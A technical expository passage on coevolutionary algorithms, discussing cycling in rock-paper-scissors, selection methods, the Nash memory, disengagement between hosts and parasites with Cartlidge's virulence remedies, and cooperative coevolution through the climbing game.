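Jaśkowski and Krawiec compared COSA with IPCA and three versions of LAPCA on COMPARE-ON-ONE, using two, three and five numbers per player. The populations had 20 candidates and 20 tests, and each run ended after a million matches. They measured the best archived candidate by its lowest number, which exposes overspecialization, and by its expected utility. COSA had the best average over ten runs on both measures at every size. With five numbers, neither IPCA nor LAPCA substantially raised the lowest number.

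IPCA's guarantee still holds despite that result, because an archive can make monotonic progress by adding different kinds of specialists while the weakest skill of its best member stays the same.

Part of COSA's lead came from its smaller archive. Every archived candidate or test uses up matches, so a larger archive allows fewer generations. The table gives the average number of generations completed in a million matches.

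| Numbers per player | COSA | IPCA | LAPCA, 3 layers | LAPCA, 5 layers | LAPCA, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 981 | 408 | 915 | 763 | 488 |
| 3 | 928 | 344 | 381 | 133 | 51 |
| 5 | 706 | 345 | 105 | 59 | 41 |

With five numbers, COSA ran for twice as many generations as IPCA and nearly seven times as many as the fastest LAPCA, which could explain much of the gap. With two numbers, though, the three-layer LAPCA ran for almost as many generations as COSA and still fell behind, so the choice of stored tests must also have mattered there.

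In all of these runs, the population's fitness was still the count of tests passed. The archives reduced overspecialization by changing which individuals survived to become parents. This again suggests that averaging was not the main fault. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because COSA starts from the candidate with the best weakest skill, which builds a preference for balance into the archive. That preference should help COSA on the lowest number, but expected utility does not reward balance in the same way, and COSA led on both measures.

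LAPCA's poor performance surprised Jaśkowski and Krawiec, because earlier work on a similar problem had found it better than IPCA. They suspected that the lack of crossover let LAPCA's layers fill with undominated candidates, but did not test this. The ranking of the archives may therefore depend on details of the search unrelated to how each archive defines a solution. They also left open whether COMPARE-ON-ONE resembles most practical problems.

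### Telling focusing from intransitivity

Focusing and intransitivity can look alike. If the tests check the first number for a while and then the second, the candidates will shift from (9, 1) to (1, 9), and may shift back when the tests do. An observer would see old strategies return, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though (9, 9) would have passed both sets of tests.

Intransitivity and focusing produce the return in different ways. Intransitivity is a property of the outcomes, so a loop among three players remains no matter how carefully their opponents are chosen. Focusing depends on which opponents the population happens to contain, and a balanced set of tests removes it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replaying the strategies against each other and against a fixed, varied set of opponents.

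Bucci and Pollack (2003) studied this distinction in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*. They proved that a large class of coevolutionary problems can be laid out in a space with several ordered dimensions, so that each problem amounts to comparing numbers. Number games are therefore less of a special case than they seem. Bucci and Pollack also designed a simple algorithm to counter both focusing and intransitivity, and tested it on number games. Contrary to expectation, focusing in games without loops could cause more trouble than intransitivity did. A game without loops is therefore not necessarily safe for coevolution.

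Loops can also be less harmful than the most-similar game suggests. Funes and Pujals analyzed a search with a single player, which a mutant replaces whenever the mutant beats it. They studied the two-number version of the most-similar game and a focusing game of Bucci's, in which a newcomer wins if it is higher on either number. They proved that the player's direction of travel depends on the average winning mutation. If mutations fall evenly within a circle of radius 1, that average is about +0.12 on each number in the most-similar game and +0.14 in the focusing game. Many steps make the player worse, but over time both numbers rise at a steady rate.

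This holds only while the numbers can grow forever. In a bounded space, a best player can exist, but Funes and Pujals prove that the search never settles on it if the game has loops. Near the top corner there is little room to raise both numbers, but a mutant can still win the most-similar game by gaining 0.01 on one number and losing 0.5 on the other. Eventually such a mutant appears and replaces the nearly perfect player.

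## Cycling in rock-paper-scissors and predator-prey robots

Rock-paper-scissors has no best player, unlike the most-similar game, which can have one even if a search keeps moving away from it. Its only equilibrium is to play all three moves equally often, which a population could represent by containing equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. Working through a few generations shows why ordinary selection doesn't reach that mix.

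### Twelve generations of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that 50% of a very large population plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors. Everyone plays everyone, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A move's average score is the share of the population that it beats plus half its own share:

- rock: 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45
- paper: 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65
- scissors: 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40

The population's average score is 0.5, because every match divides one point between two players. Under fitness-proportional selection, a move's new share is its old share multiplied by its score and divided by that average. Rock falls to 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 45%, paper rises to 39% and scissors falls to 16%.

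The product of the three shares shows whether the population has moved closer to equal thirds. It peaks at 1/27, or 0.0370, when the shares are equal. Here it falls from 0.0300 to 0.0281, so the population has moved further away. Repeating the calculation of the shares gives the following values.

| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0300 |
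| 1 | 45.0% | 39.0% | 16.0% | 0.0281 |
| 3 | 22.4% | 60.2% | 17.4% | 0.0235 |
| 6 | 6.2% | 40.3% | 53.5% | 0.0134 |
| 9 | 18.5% | 2.2% | 79.4% | 0.0032 |
| 12 | 78.4% | 0.6% | 21.0% | 0.0010 |

The same thing happens from any other unequal starting mixture. The scores of the three moves always add up to 1.5, because against any opponent one move wins, one draws and one loses. Each generation multiplies the product of the shares by the product of the three scores, divided by 0.5³. Numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so this multiplier is below 1 unless every score is 0.5, which happens only when the three shares are equal.

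By generation 12 rock leads again, but with 78% instead of 50%. Paper is down to 0.6%, which is less than one player in a population of 100. If paper dies out, nothing beats rock, and rock eliminates scissors. The cycle can then start again only if a mutation brings paper back.

Adding 9 to every payoff slows the spiral without moving the equilibrium. The scores become 9.45, 9.65 and 9.40, which are almost equal in proportion, so the shares change little in one generation, to 49.7%, 30.5% and 19.8%. The product falls only from 0.03000 to 0.02999. As the steps shrink toward zero, we get the continuous replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory. In that model the product stays constant and the population goes round the same closed loop forever.

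### How the selection method changes the outcome

In *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005) chose simple games in which proportional selection reaches a mixed equilibrium, and asked whether other common selection methods reach it too.

In a small made-up game of this kind with two strategies, X and Y, two players of the same kind earn 1 each, but when X meets Y, X earns 3 and Y earns 2. X scores higher than Y when it makes up less than two thirds of the population, and Y scores higher when X makes up more, so the equilibrium is two thirds X. Starting from 40% X, proportional selection raises X's share to 51%, 58% and 62% in successive generations, and it continues towards two thirds.

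Truncation selection instead keeps the better half of the population and copies it. At 40% X, the X players score 2.2 and the Y players 1.4, so the better half consists of all the X players and a few of the Y players, and X jumps to 80%. Y now scores higher, so every Y player survives and X drops back to 60%. At 60%, X scores higher again, and the X players fill the whole better half, so Y disappears. The population then stays all X, even though this isn't an equilibrium, because a lone Y would score 2 while everyone else scores 1.

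Besides truncation, Ficici and his colleagues tested tournament selection (draw a few individuals and keep the best), linear ranking (reproduce according to rank), and two schemes that keep the best individuals, either from the offspring alone or from the offspring and their parents together. None of these methods reached the mixed equilibrium under any conditions. The populations settled on points that have no justification in game theory, cycled, or behaved chaotically. Boltzmann selection, which weights individuals by an exponential function of their scores, did reach the equilibrium, but only when selection was weak. Stronger selection produced chaos or limit cycles, which are loops that draw in nearby populations.

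Ficici and colleagues studied games in which the total payoff varies from match to match, so their results don't carry over directly to rock-paper-scissors, where one player gains what the other loses. The results still expose a gap in our second check, which changes only the aggregation rule, or how a candidate's outcomes become a score. In their study the score was always the same average, and the differences came from how scores became offspring. A programmer who picks tournament selection for convenience unknowingly rules out a mixed equilibrium in games like these, which supports Ficici's claim that algorithms contain goals nobody chose.

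### Does a cycle have a target?

Limit cycles and chaos are a problem for the other half of his claim, that the algorithm optimizes what it implements. A population that repeatedly cycles through the same states does not seem to be optimizing anything, so it is odd to say that it has the wrong target.

If a population returns to its starting point, no measure of its quality can have risen throughout the cycle. Such a measure would have to be higher at the end than at the start, but the population is the same at both points, so the measure must be the same too.

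The outward spiral is different because the product of the shares falls in every generation. We could say that proportional selection minimizes this product. That would be a substantive claim, because we derived it from the selection rule and it correctly predicts that moves will become rare. In that sense, the algorithm's target is to get rid of the mixture, which nobody would choose.

The objection can also be answered for the closed loop, because the population's average over time is the Nash equilibrium. In the continuous model, a move's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its score minus 0.5. Over one full loop, each share returns to its starting value, so growth and shrinkage cancel out and each move's score averages 0.5. Scores are weighted sums of the shares, so every move would also score 0.5 against the average population, which is possible only if that population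 is one-third rock, one-third paper and one-third scissors.

So whether the run finds the equilibrium depends on what the programmer reports at the end. The usual choice is the best individual in the last generation, which here is a single move that an opponent can always beat. The last generation as a mixture is a little better, but still unbalanced. The average over the whole run is the equilibrium. Researchers call the rule for choosing what to report an output mechanism. For a population that never settles, this rule is as much a part of the implemented solution concept as selection is.

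When a population cycles, its average over time doesn't always converge. In the run in the table, the average over generations 0 to 11 is 25% rock, 31% paper and 44% scissors, which is closer to equal thirds than most individual generations are. But later loops bring the population closer to a single move and keep it there longer, so the running average swings back and forth instead of settling.

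Other rules for choosing a run's output have the same kind of limit. Benford and Lehre analyze one that takes the candidate with the best worst-case result against the current opponents. In a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, with one strategy for each side, the rule always finds that pair if both strategies are present. In rock-paper-scissors, with all three moves present, every move's worst result is a loss, so the rule has to pick one at random. They call the question of when to stop a run and what to extract from it a major open problem.

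Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal is the best average score with each move counted once, rock, paper and scissors all score 0.5, so every population in the table is equally good. If the goal is the Pareto set, all three moves belong to it, so a cycling population succeeds as long as it keeps all three. If the goal is the equilibrium, the cycle is a failure. It is a case of a wrong target, so long as "target" covers both the selection rule and the output mechanism and doesn't imply that the population is heading for a particular state. It is not a search or estimation failure, because our population was effectively infinite and we computed every score exactly, and no move exploited a fault in the scoring.

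Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, distinguishes the loop in a game's outcomes, which exists before anything evolves, from the cycling that appears across generations. He argues that the cycling comes from a mismatch over time between subjective and objective fitness. In his worked example, a player's rating, calculated like a chess rating from all its results so far, rises from 1600 to 1630 and then 1642, while its tournament score falls from 4 to 3 and then 1. If the designer cares about the rating, selection by tournament score will be increasingly likely to discard a player that is improving.

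This account works well when there is an outside standard, as in the number games. Pure rock-paper-scissors has no such standard for single moves, since none is better than the others, yet the population still cycles. Richter also notes that game playing allows different choices of objective fitness, so a designer has to choose one before measuring the mismatch.

### Storing the mixture

If the equilibrium is the intended solution, the most direct remedy is to store it outside the population. Ficici and Pollack designed an archive, the Nash memory, that does this. It has two parts. The first, N, holds the strategies in the current best mixture together with their probabilities. The second, M, holds strategies that the mixture doesn't use at present but may need later. Scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the memory works as follows:

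1. The search, which can be any coevolutionary algorithm, proposes new strategies.
2. Each one plays against the mixture in N, and those with an average above 0 go through as winners.
3. The winners, N and M all play one another, and the program calculates an equilibrium of this small game by linear programming.
4. The strategies that the equilibrium uses become the new N. The rest go into M, and if M is over its size limit, the program throws some of them out.

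Suppose N starts with rock alone. The search proposes scissors, which loses to rock, so nothing changes. It then proposes paper, which wins. The equilibrium between paper and rock is to play paper every time, so paper replaces rock in N and rock moves to M. When the search proposes scissors again, scissors beats paper, so the program solves the game with all three moves and assigns each a probability of one third. No move averages more than 0 against that mixture, so the memory stops changing, even if the population that supplies the proposals keeps cycling.

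Rock was in M when it was needed. If M had no room, the program would have discarded rock when paper arrived. Scissors would then have replaced paper, rock would have replaced scissors, and the memory itself would have cycled. Steady progress towards the equilibrium is therefore guaranteed only if the memory is large enough. The guarantee rests on the monotonicity that Ficici proved for Nash equilibria.

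Ficici and Pollack tested the memory on the most-similar game, where it did better than a dominance tournament, an archive that accepts a newcomer only if it beats every earlier champion. In rock-paper-scissors, a tournament that has accepted rock and then paper rejects scissors because it loses to rock, so paper stays champion permanently.

Nash memory requires extra computation because the stored strategies must all play one another and the program must solve a game every time a winner appears. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, noted that an unlimited archive might be unworkable in a game as large as Othello, and used a limited one. The original design also requires a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended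 it to games where the two sides differ, such as a chase.

### Robots that beat their ancestors

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano coevolved a population of predator robots with a population of prey robots. They had noticed that such populations may cycle between classes of strategies. Miconi describes their attempt to prevent this, which is a clear example of how a remedy for cycling can do harm.

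Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment in two ways. In one, each robot faced the current champion of the other population. In the other, it also faced that population's earlier champions, a setup called a hall of fame. A robot that could no longer handle an old strategy would now score lower, so they could expect steadier progress.

Robots evolved with a hall of fame were significantly better at defeating their own ancestors than robots evolved without one. But when Nolfi and Floreano matched the two groups against each other, the hall-of-fame robots lost in some conditions, so their progress had been more reliable but had not gone as far.

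Miconi's distinction between local, historical and global progress applies here. Without a hall of fame, selection favored a very narrow form of local progress, since everything depended on one opponent. With the hall of fame, it favored historical progress, measured against all the champions so far. Nolfi and Floreano presumably wanted global progress, which would include doing well against robots from a different run. Neither setup selected for that, and the hall of fame did worse even though it was closer in theory.

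A likely reason, which Nolfi and Floreano pointed out, is that a permanent gallery makes the challenges less varied. The newest champion is one opponent in ten after ten generations but only one in a hundred after a hundred, so each new champion changes a robot's score less than the one before. The score gradually becomes something like a fixed fitness function, made up of whatever strategies the population happened to produce. If the population used the same trick for fifty generations, that trick counts fifty times, just as T1 and T2 gave the same kind of test double weight in the earlier table.

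Part of this problem is sampling. If the search went on until it had met every possible opponent, doing better against past opponents would mean doing better against all of them. Miconi accepts this but doubts it is useful, since the search may have to cover most of the space first. Until then, it may discard candidates that do worse against the opponents it has met but better against the rest. A longer run wouldn't necessarily fix the separate problem of weighting, because the gallery counts opponents by how often they were champion. The robots are therefore a mixed case, because they are tested against too few kinds of opponent and scored by an average that nobody deliberately chose.

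The contest between the groups is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the historical progress didn't carry over to one set of new opponents. In a game with loops, a group can lose to one set of opponents and still be better against most others, just as the strongest player in Miconi's example loses only to Z.

The output mechanism also matters here. Choosing the best reply to a list of all past champions is almost the same as fictitious play, a game-theory procedure in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In zero-sum games, those averages converge to an equilibrium, although the individual moves may keep cycling. If the chase was zero-sum and Nolfi and Floreano's search had found the best reply each time, the right output would have been the whole hall of fame, with each champion played equally often, because the latest robot alone may be no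 better than the latest move in rock-paper-scissors.

### Keeping an equilibrium in the population

Archives don't stop the population from drifting away from an equilibrium. To find out when the population itself keeps one, Benford and Lehre take two populations and measure the share of all possible pairings, one member from each, that form an equilibrium. They call an algorithm stable at some level, say 60%, if populations that start at or above that level are overwhelmingly likely to stay there for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

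Mutation is the main threat to stability. No selection method is stable at a level above q, the chance that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. If q is 0.5, for example, mutation alters half the choices of even a method that picks the equilibrium pair every time, so the method can't hold a 60% share. Benford and Lehre prove this limit for solutions with a single pair, under the usual kinds of mutation and for large enough problems.

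Real selection methods need gentler mutation than that. One that Benford and Lehre analyze draws two pairs at random and keeps the first if neither of its members would do worse than its counterpart in the second, judged against the first pair's own opponents. Otherwise it keeps the second. For games with a single strict equilibrium, they prove that this method is stable at level γ if

q > 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)².

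The requirement is mildest at γ = 9/16, where q must exceed about 0.79. At γ = 1/4, q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the theorem gives no guarantee at or below that level. A new equilibrium may therefore be lost before it spreads. Benford and Lehre regard this as perhaps the most important gap in their results, although some algorithms did better in their experiments on particular games. Those experiments used populations of 10,000 and three zero-sum games with known equilibria, and in every case the observed boundary between stable and unstable runs fell between the theoretical limits.

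None of this applies to rock-paper-scissors, because its equilibrium isn't strict. Every move scores 0.5 against an equal mix of the three, so a player who deviates from that mix loses nothing, and selection doesn't push the population back to it. No single pair of individuals is the equilibrium either.

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) addresses the mixed case by changing how candidates are scored. Each population keeps one chosen individual, called a marker, in place for many generations. A candidate's score combines its result against a marker with its average result against a sample of current opponents, and the program replaces the marker only when candidates do well enough on both. The marker keeps part of the score steady while the opponents change, somewhat like a hall of fame with one member.

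Shi and colleagues added markers to an evolution strategy, a method that moves a probability distribution towards the samples that score best. They tested it on rock-paper-scissors and on versions with 100 and 1,000 moves. The table shows how far each method ended from the equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero at the equilibrium. OGDA follows the gradient of the payoffs. PSRO, rather like the Nash memory, keeps adding good replies to a set and solving the game among them.

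| Method | 3 moves | 100 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy alone | 0.0882 | 0.0122 | 0.0114 |
| Evolution strategy with markers | 0.0005 | 0.0043 | 0.0108 |
| OGDA | 0.000005 | 0.0113 | 0.0112 |
| PSRO | 0.0007 | 0.0117 | 0.0011 |

Without markers, the evolution strategy ended further from the equilibrium than it began in all three games, much like the population in our first table. With markers, it ended closer in all three. Shi and colleagues claim that only their method combines superior final precision with strong convergence across all the games, but their own figures don't support this. In the three-move game, OGDA came about a hundred times closer to the equilibrium than the evolution strategy with markers did. In the 1,000-move game, PSRO came about ten times closer, and the markers reduced the starting distance by only about 4 percent.

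They also tried two coordination games, in which players do best by settling on matching choices and there is no cycle to escape. In these games, the evolution strategy reached the intended outcome just as well without markers.

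## Disengagement between hosts and parasites

In disengagement, unlike in cycling, the populations stop responding to each other. One population wins every contest, so the members of each population all score the same, and both populations change only through random mutation. Researchers also call this a loss of gradient. They usually follow Hillis in calling the candidates hosts and the tests parasites.

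### How strong tests stop being useful

Take the simple number game, in which the higher number wins, with three hosts and three parasites.

| | Parasite 49 | Parasite 51 | Parasite 70 | Host's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 48 | loses | loses | loses | 0 |
| Host 50 | wins | loses | loses | 1 |
| Host 52 | wins | wins | loses | 2 |
| Parasite's wins | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

The hosts' scores rank them correctly, but only because of the two weaker parasites. Parasite 70 beats every host, so its results don't distinguish between them. It also has the most wins, so it leaves the most offspring. If the next parasites are 68, 70 and 71, every host scores 0 and every parasite scores 3.

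*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes this route into disengagement and notes that it is more likely when one side has the easier job. At the start of a run, for example, evading a pursuer is often much easier than catching an evader.

Drift is harmful because random changes tend to undo what selection has built up. In Cartlidge's version of the number game, each individual is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its number is the count of ones. Each position has a 3% chance of mutating in every generation, and a mutated position in a host becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Without selection, the offspring of a host with n ones has on average

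n + 0.03 × (50 − n)

ones. A line of hosts that had reached 95 would therefore fall to about 72 in 23 generations and end up near 50. Cartlidge gave the parasites' mutations a bias towards 1, to imitate a side with an easier job. With a 75% bias they drift towards 75, so they stay ahead of the hosts even when selection has stopped on both sides.

Disengagement can make coevolution worse than no coevolution. When Cartlidge replaced the evolving parasites with random ones, the hosts stayed at around 60 ones, because only a few parasites were close enough to the hosts' level to distinguish between them. Coevolving hosts that stayed engaged reached about 90 ones, but disengaged hosts fell to about 50.

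The populations can also disengage because the hosts have succeeded. If every sorting network sorts every possible list, all the lists score zero and start to drift. Cartlidge points out that the lists may then become easier, which lets faulty networks survive.

### Changing the hosts' solution concept doesn't help

All three hosts score 0 against each of parasites 68, 70 and 71, so they have the same average and the same worst result, and none dominates another. If we treat the current individuals as the whole game, every pairing is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can change the result by switching. Weighting the tests equally was enough to make A win in the run that ended with C, but no weighting can separate the hosts here because their scores are identical on every test.

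This makes disengagement the hardest case for Ficici's claim. If the wrong solution concept caused the failure, a different one should prevent it, but no change to the hosts' solution concept prevents it.

Some disengagement is only an error of estimation. Cartlidge distinguishes full disengagement, in which individuals get equal scores no matter which current opponents they meet, from a contingent kind, in which they would have scored differently against other members of the same opposing population. Playing more matches can fix the contingent kind. In his experiments, larger populations and larger samples of opponents made disengagement rarer but didn't eliminate the risk. Full disengagement persists even when evaluation is exact, since in our example every host could play every parasite and still score 0.

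The disengagement would end, though, if the search for hosts were unlimited. A large enough population would contain a mutant host with 72 ones, which would beat all three parasites and restore the fitness differences that selection needs. From the hosts' side, then, disengagement looks like a search failure.

### What the parasites were selected for

A defender of Ficici can reply that the parasites have a target too. Scoring by victories ranks parasite 70 first, 51 second and 49 last, but a designer who wants to rank the three hosts needs 49 and 51, not 70.

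Suppose a parasite plays h hosts and beats a share x of them, with no draws. It tells apart every pair that contains one host it beat and one host it lost to. The number of such pairs is

h²x(1 − x).

This number rises until the parasite beats half the hosts, then falls, reaching zero when it beats them all. Early in a run, when parasites are weak, more victories make a parasite a more useful test, but once it beats half the hosts, each further victory makes it less useful.

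Disengagement is a case of a wrong target, set for the parasites rather than the hosts. The parasites win in the intended way, by having more ones, and it is clear from the formula before any run that a parasite with a perfect score cannot tell hosts apart. The case still resembles gaming, because the score tracks the goal at first and stops tracking it under selection.

In 2004 Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack showed that tests chosen for the distinctions they make between candidates can evaluate those candidates as well as all possible tests would. To determine Pareto dominance, we can keep one test for each ordered pair of candidates, on which the first does better than the second, if such a test exists. For n candidates this requires at most n(n − 1) tests, or 600 for 25 hosts. If any test favours one candidate over another, the collection contains a test that does the same, so no further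 test can change which candidates dominate which. In our example, parasites 49 and 51 are enough.

The reasoning doesn't apply to averages, which depend on how many tests make each distinction. The search also has to find the right tests. Once no parasite in the population distinguishes between any hosts, a reward for distinctions gives every parasite zero, so selection can't favor one parasite over another there either.

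### Rewarding parasites for losing sometimes

In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock took a remedy for disengagement from biology. A cold spreads through contact between people, so it benefits from leaving its host well enough to go out. They therefore gave parasites the highest fitness when the hosts won 25% of their matches, and lower fitness when the hosts won fewer or more.

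In his thesis, Cartlidge used a more flexible formula. Divide a parasite's score by that of the best parasite in the same generation, and call the result x. The parasite's fitness is then

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. Fitness peaks at x = λ. The table shows what a parasite would receive after five matches if the best parasite had won all of its own.

| Wins out of 5 | Maximum virulence (λ = 1) | Moderate virulence (λ = 0.75) | Null virulence (λ = 0.5) |
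|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

Maximum virulence ranks the parasites exactly as ordinary scoring does. A parasite that wins all five matches ranks below those that win three or four under moderate virulence, and scores nothing under null virulence. The null formula simplifies to 4x(1 − x), which is proportional to the number of pairs of hosts that the parasite tells apart. This setting therefore rewards parasites for making distinctions, in line with the reply on Ficici's behalf. Cartlidge considered rewarding parasites directly for the spread they produce in the hosts' scores, but preferred his formula because it usually takes less computation and λ can be adjusted to the problem.

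He tested it on the biased number game, with 25 hosts and 25 parasites that each met five opponents per generation. With a 75% bias and maximum virulence, a typical run disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. He repeated the run from the same random seed and switched to moderate virulence at generation 250, which prevented the second episode. With moderate virulence from the start, the populations never disengaged.

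With a 90% bias and maximum virulence, the populations separated within 50 generations and stayed apart. Moderate virulence from the start kept them together, but switching to it after they had separated had no effect. These results come from single runs chosen as typical. Averages over 50 runs at each of many settings show the same pattern, and disengagement increased with both bias and virulence.

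Reduced virulence can't re-engage populations that have already disengaged, because when every parasite wins every match, they all have x = 1 and equal fitness whatever λ is. Cartlidge confirmed this by starting 30 runs at each of the three virulence settings with the populations already disengaged. The time until they re-engaged by chance did not depend on the setting. The setting does matter after they re-engage, because under maximum virulence the one parasite that has lost a match will probably leave no offspring, and the populations soon disengage again. Under the other two settings, that parasite has an advantage, and its offspring keep the populations engaged.

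### Sorting networks and mazes

Cartlidge then studied a smaller version of Hillis's problem, in which networks of 45 comparisons had to sort lists of 13 entries. Each parasite was a set of 40 lists, and each network faced one parasite per generation. He measured each network's real quality by the share of all possible inputs it sorted, a measure the algorithm did not use, and ran each condition 30 times.

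When opponents met at random, moderate and null virulence produced significantly better sorting networks than maximum virulence. With fewer than 100 networks, maximum virulence did no better than random lists. The advantage of reduced virulence shrank as the population grew. Larger populations disengage less, so we would expect this if reduced virulence worked by preventing disengagement. When networks and parasites met only their neighbours on a grid, reduced virulence was better at every population size from 25 to 225. Cartlidge calls the results suggestive but not conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyze.

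The best value of λ varies between problems and may change during a run. A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation, adjusts it automatically. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, give its rule. If X is the population's average score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then in each generation λ changes by

Δ = 0.3 × (previous Δ) + 0.00875 × (0.56 − X).

Virulence therefore falls when the average stays above 0.56 and rises when it stays below. If the average remained at 0.9, λ would soon be falling by about 0.004 per generation. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that this method evolved high-performing sorting networks and maze-navigating agents with much less computation than archives such as LAPCA.

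### Was rewarding victories a mistake?

Reduced virulence changes only how the parasites are scored, so its success supports the idea that they had the wrong target. But as with any rule change, it may have helped by making the search easier.

In one experiment, Cartlidge evolved a single population against itself, which kept it engaged, and compared the average number of ones after 600 generations. The average was 99.1 with maximum virulence, 94.8 with moderate virulence and 75.1 with null virulence. He concluded that virulence should be as high as possible without losing engagement. On this view, rewarding victories is a good target as long as the other side can keep up.

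The experiment is less decisive than it looks from those numbers. With only one population, every player was both host and parasite, so lowering the virulence also rewarded losing among the players whose performance was measured. With two populations, the hosts gain by winning at every virulence setting. Lowering the virulence still had a smaller drawback in the two-population runs. Under maximum virulence the populations came close to 100 ones before they separated, while under moderate virulence they stayed together at a somewhat lower level.

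Disengagement in this game therefore happens only if the parasites' reward removes the tests that distinguish between hosts and the search for better hosts is too weak to manage without those tests. Ficici's explanation fits the first condition but not the second.

### Slowing the leader and helping the follower

Substitution of the fittest, the method that Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge propose, starts from ordinary scoring, with no special reward for parasites that lose. In each generation the program calculates the gap δ between the average scores of the two populations. If the gap has grown, the program replaces

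κ = n × δ^(1/δ)

individuals in each population of n, rounding up. With n = 25 and δ = 0.5, κ is 7. In the trailing population, copies of the seven best replace the seven worst. In the leading population, copies of the seven worst replace the seven best. The program then adds δ to every score in the trailing population and subtracts it in the leading one, keeping all scores between 0 and 1. In the experiments the better of two randomly drawn individuals reproduced, so this last step mattered only when it pushed scores to a limit and made them tie.

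The method changes the selection rule, although only some of the time and without anyone having to choose a value for λ. Whenever the gap grows, the program discards the parasites with the most victories, which reverses the usual reward. Even if the method works, then, that wouldn't show that the parasites never needed a different target. The method also can't repair a complete separation. At δ = 1, κ equals n and all members of each population have the same score, so the replacements change nothing.

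Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared substitution with autonomous virulence adaptation on the number game. They tested many combinations of host and parasite bias, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs for 38 combinations, and virulence adaptation did so for 12. The comparison somewhat favours substitution, because virulence adaptation had been tuned for a narrower range of biases and shorter runs. The two methods found perfect hosts about equally often, and each did so in every run for 18 combinations. When the biases were very unequal, such as 10% for hosts and 90% for parasites, virulence adaptation produced better hosts.

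In a later test on a more practical problem, recommending meals and exercise, this time virulence adaptation kept the populations engaged more reliably, but substitution produced better recommendations. Substitution also did better than ordinary evolution with a single population, while coevolution without any remedy did worse. The virulence methods used settings from earlier studies, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference. In both tests, the method that better prevented disengagement did not find clearly better solutions. Engagement helps the search, but a designer who selected for it alone would again have a target that differs from the goal.

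### Finer outcomes

These remedies all change which individuals reproduce. Another approach is to get more information from each match. Miconi evolved creatures that competed in a simulated physical world, and he never encountered a loss of gradient in his tasks. He attributes this to scoring with real numbers instead of wins and losses, so that even in a hopelessly outclassed population, some creatures scored better than others.

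In the number game, hosts 48, 50 and 52 all lose to parasite 70, but by 22, 20 and 18. If the program records these margins, the hosts' correct order reappears, even though the parasites and the averaging rule stay the same. The ties therefore also resulted from the interaction function, which turned three different performances into the same outcome.

Adding up many pass-or-fail results is not enough to prevent disengagement. In Cartlidge's sorting experiment, a network could score from 0 to 40, depending on how many of its parasite's lists it sorted, yet the populations still went through periods of disengagement. A network received no credit for getting a list almost in order.

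A program could restore a gradient by giving partial credit for each entry in the right place, but someone would then have to decide how much an almost-sorted list is worth, and that choice can change which network wins. A network that always leaves the same two positions the wrong way round sorts no list of 13 different numbers, yet it puts 11 of the 13 entries in place and scores 85%. Another network might sort 70% of lists perfectly and put a third of the entries in place on the rest, for a score of 80%. The first network wins under partial credit, but the second would win if only fully sorted lists counted.

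## Cooperating populations that settle for robust parts

Unlike competing hosts and parasites, the populations in cooperative coevolution each evolve one part of a joint solution, and the parts succeed or fail together. Bull and Liu (2023), in *On Cooperative Coevolution and Global Crossover*, describe these algorithms as dividing a problem into subproblems and applying an evolutionary algorithm to them. To evolve a football team, for example, one population could hold goalkeepers and another defenders. A goalkeeper has no score of its own, so the program puts it in teams with partners from the other populations and scores it by the teams' average result.

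Evolving each part of a solution in its own population is attractive because it makes the search smaller. If a solution has two parts with 1,000 options each, there are a million possible pairs, but each population has to search only 1,000 options.

Cooperation removes some of the earlier difficulties. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003), both partners always receive the same payoff, which rules out loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors. But the populations often miss the best joint solution because they move towards regions where many strategies do well with the current partners, a problem Wiegand calls relative overgeneralization. A part that does passably with many partners can then displace a part that is excellent with one partner and poor with the rest.

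### The climbing game

The climbing game is a small example with three options for each of two parts. One population evolves the row part and the other the column part, and both partners receive the number in the cell.

| Row part | Partner a | Partner b | Partner c | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 | 11 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |

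The best pair is a with a, which earns 11. But if the partners are an even mix of a, b and c, row a has the worst average and row c has the best. In the column population, c also has the best average, at 3.67, compared with −6.33 for a and −7.67 for b. So c spreads in both populations and a becomes rare.

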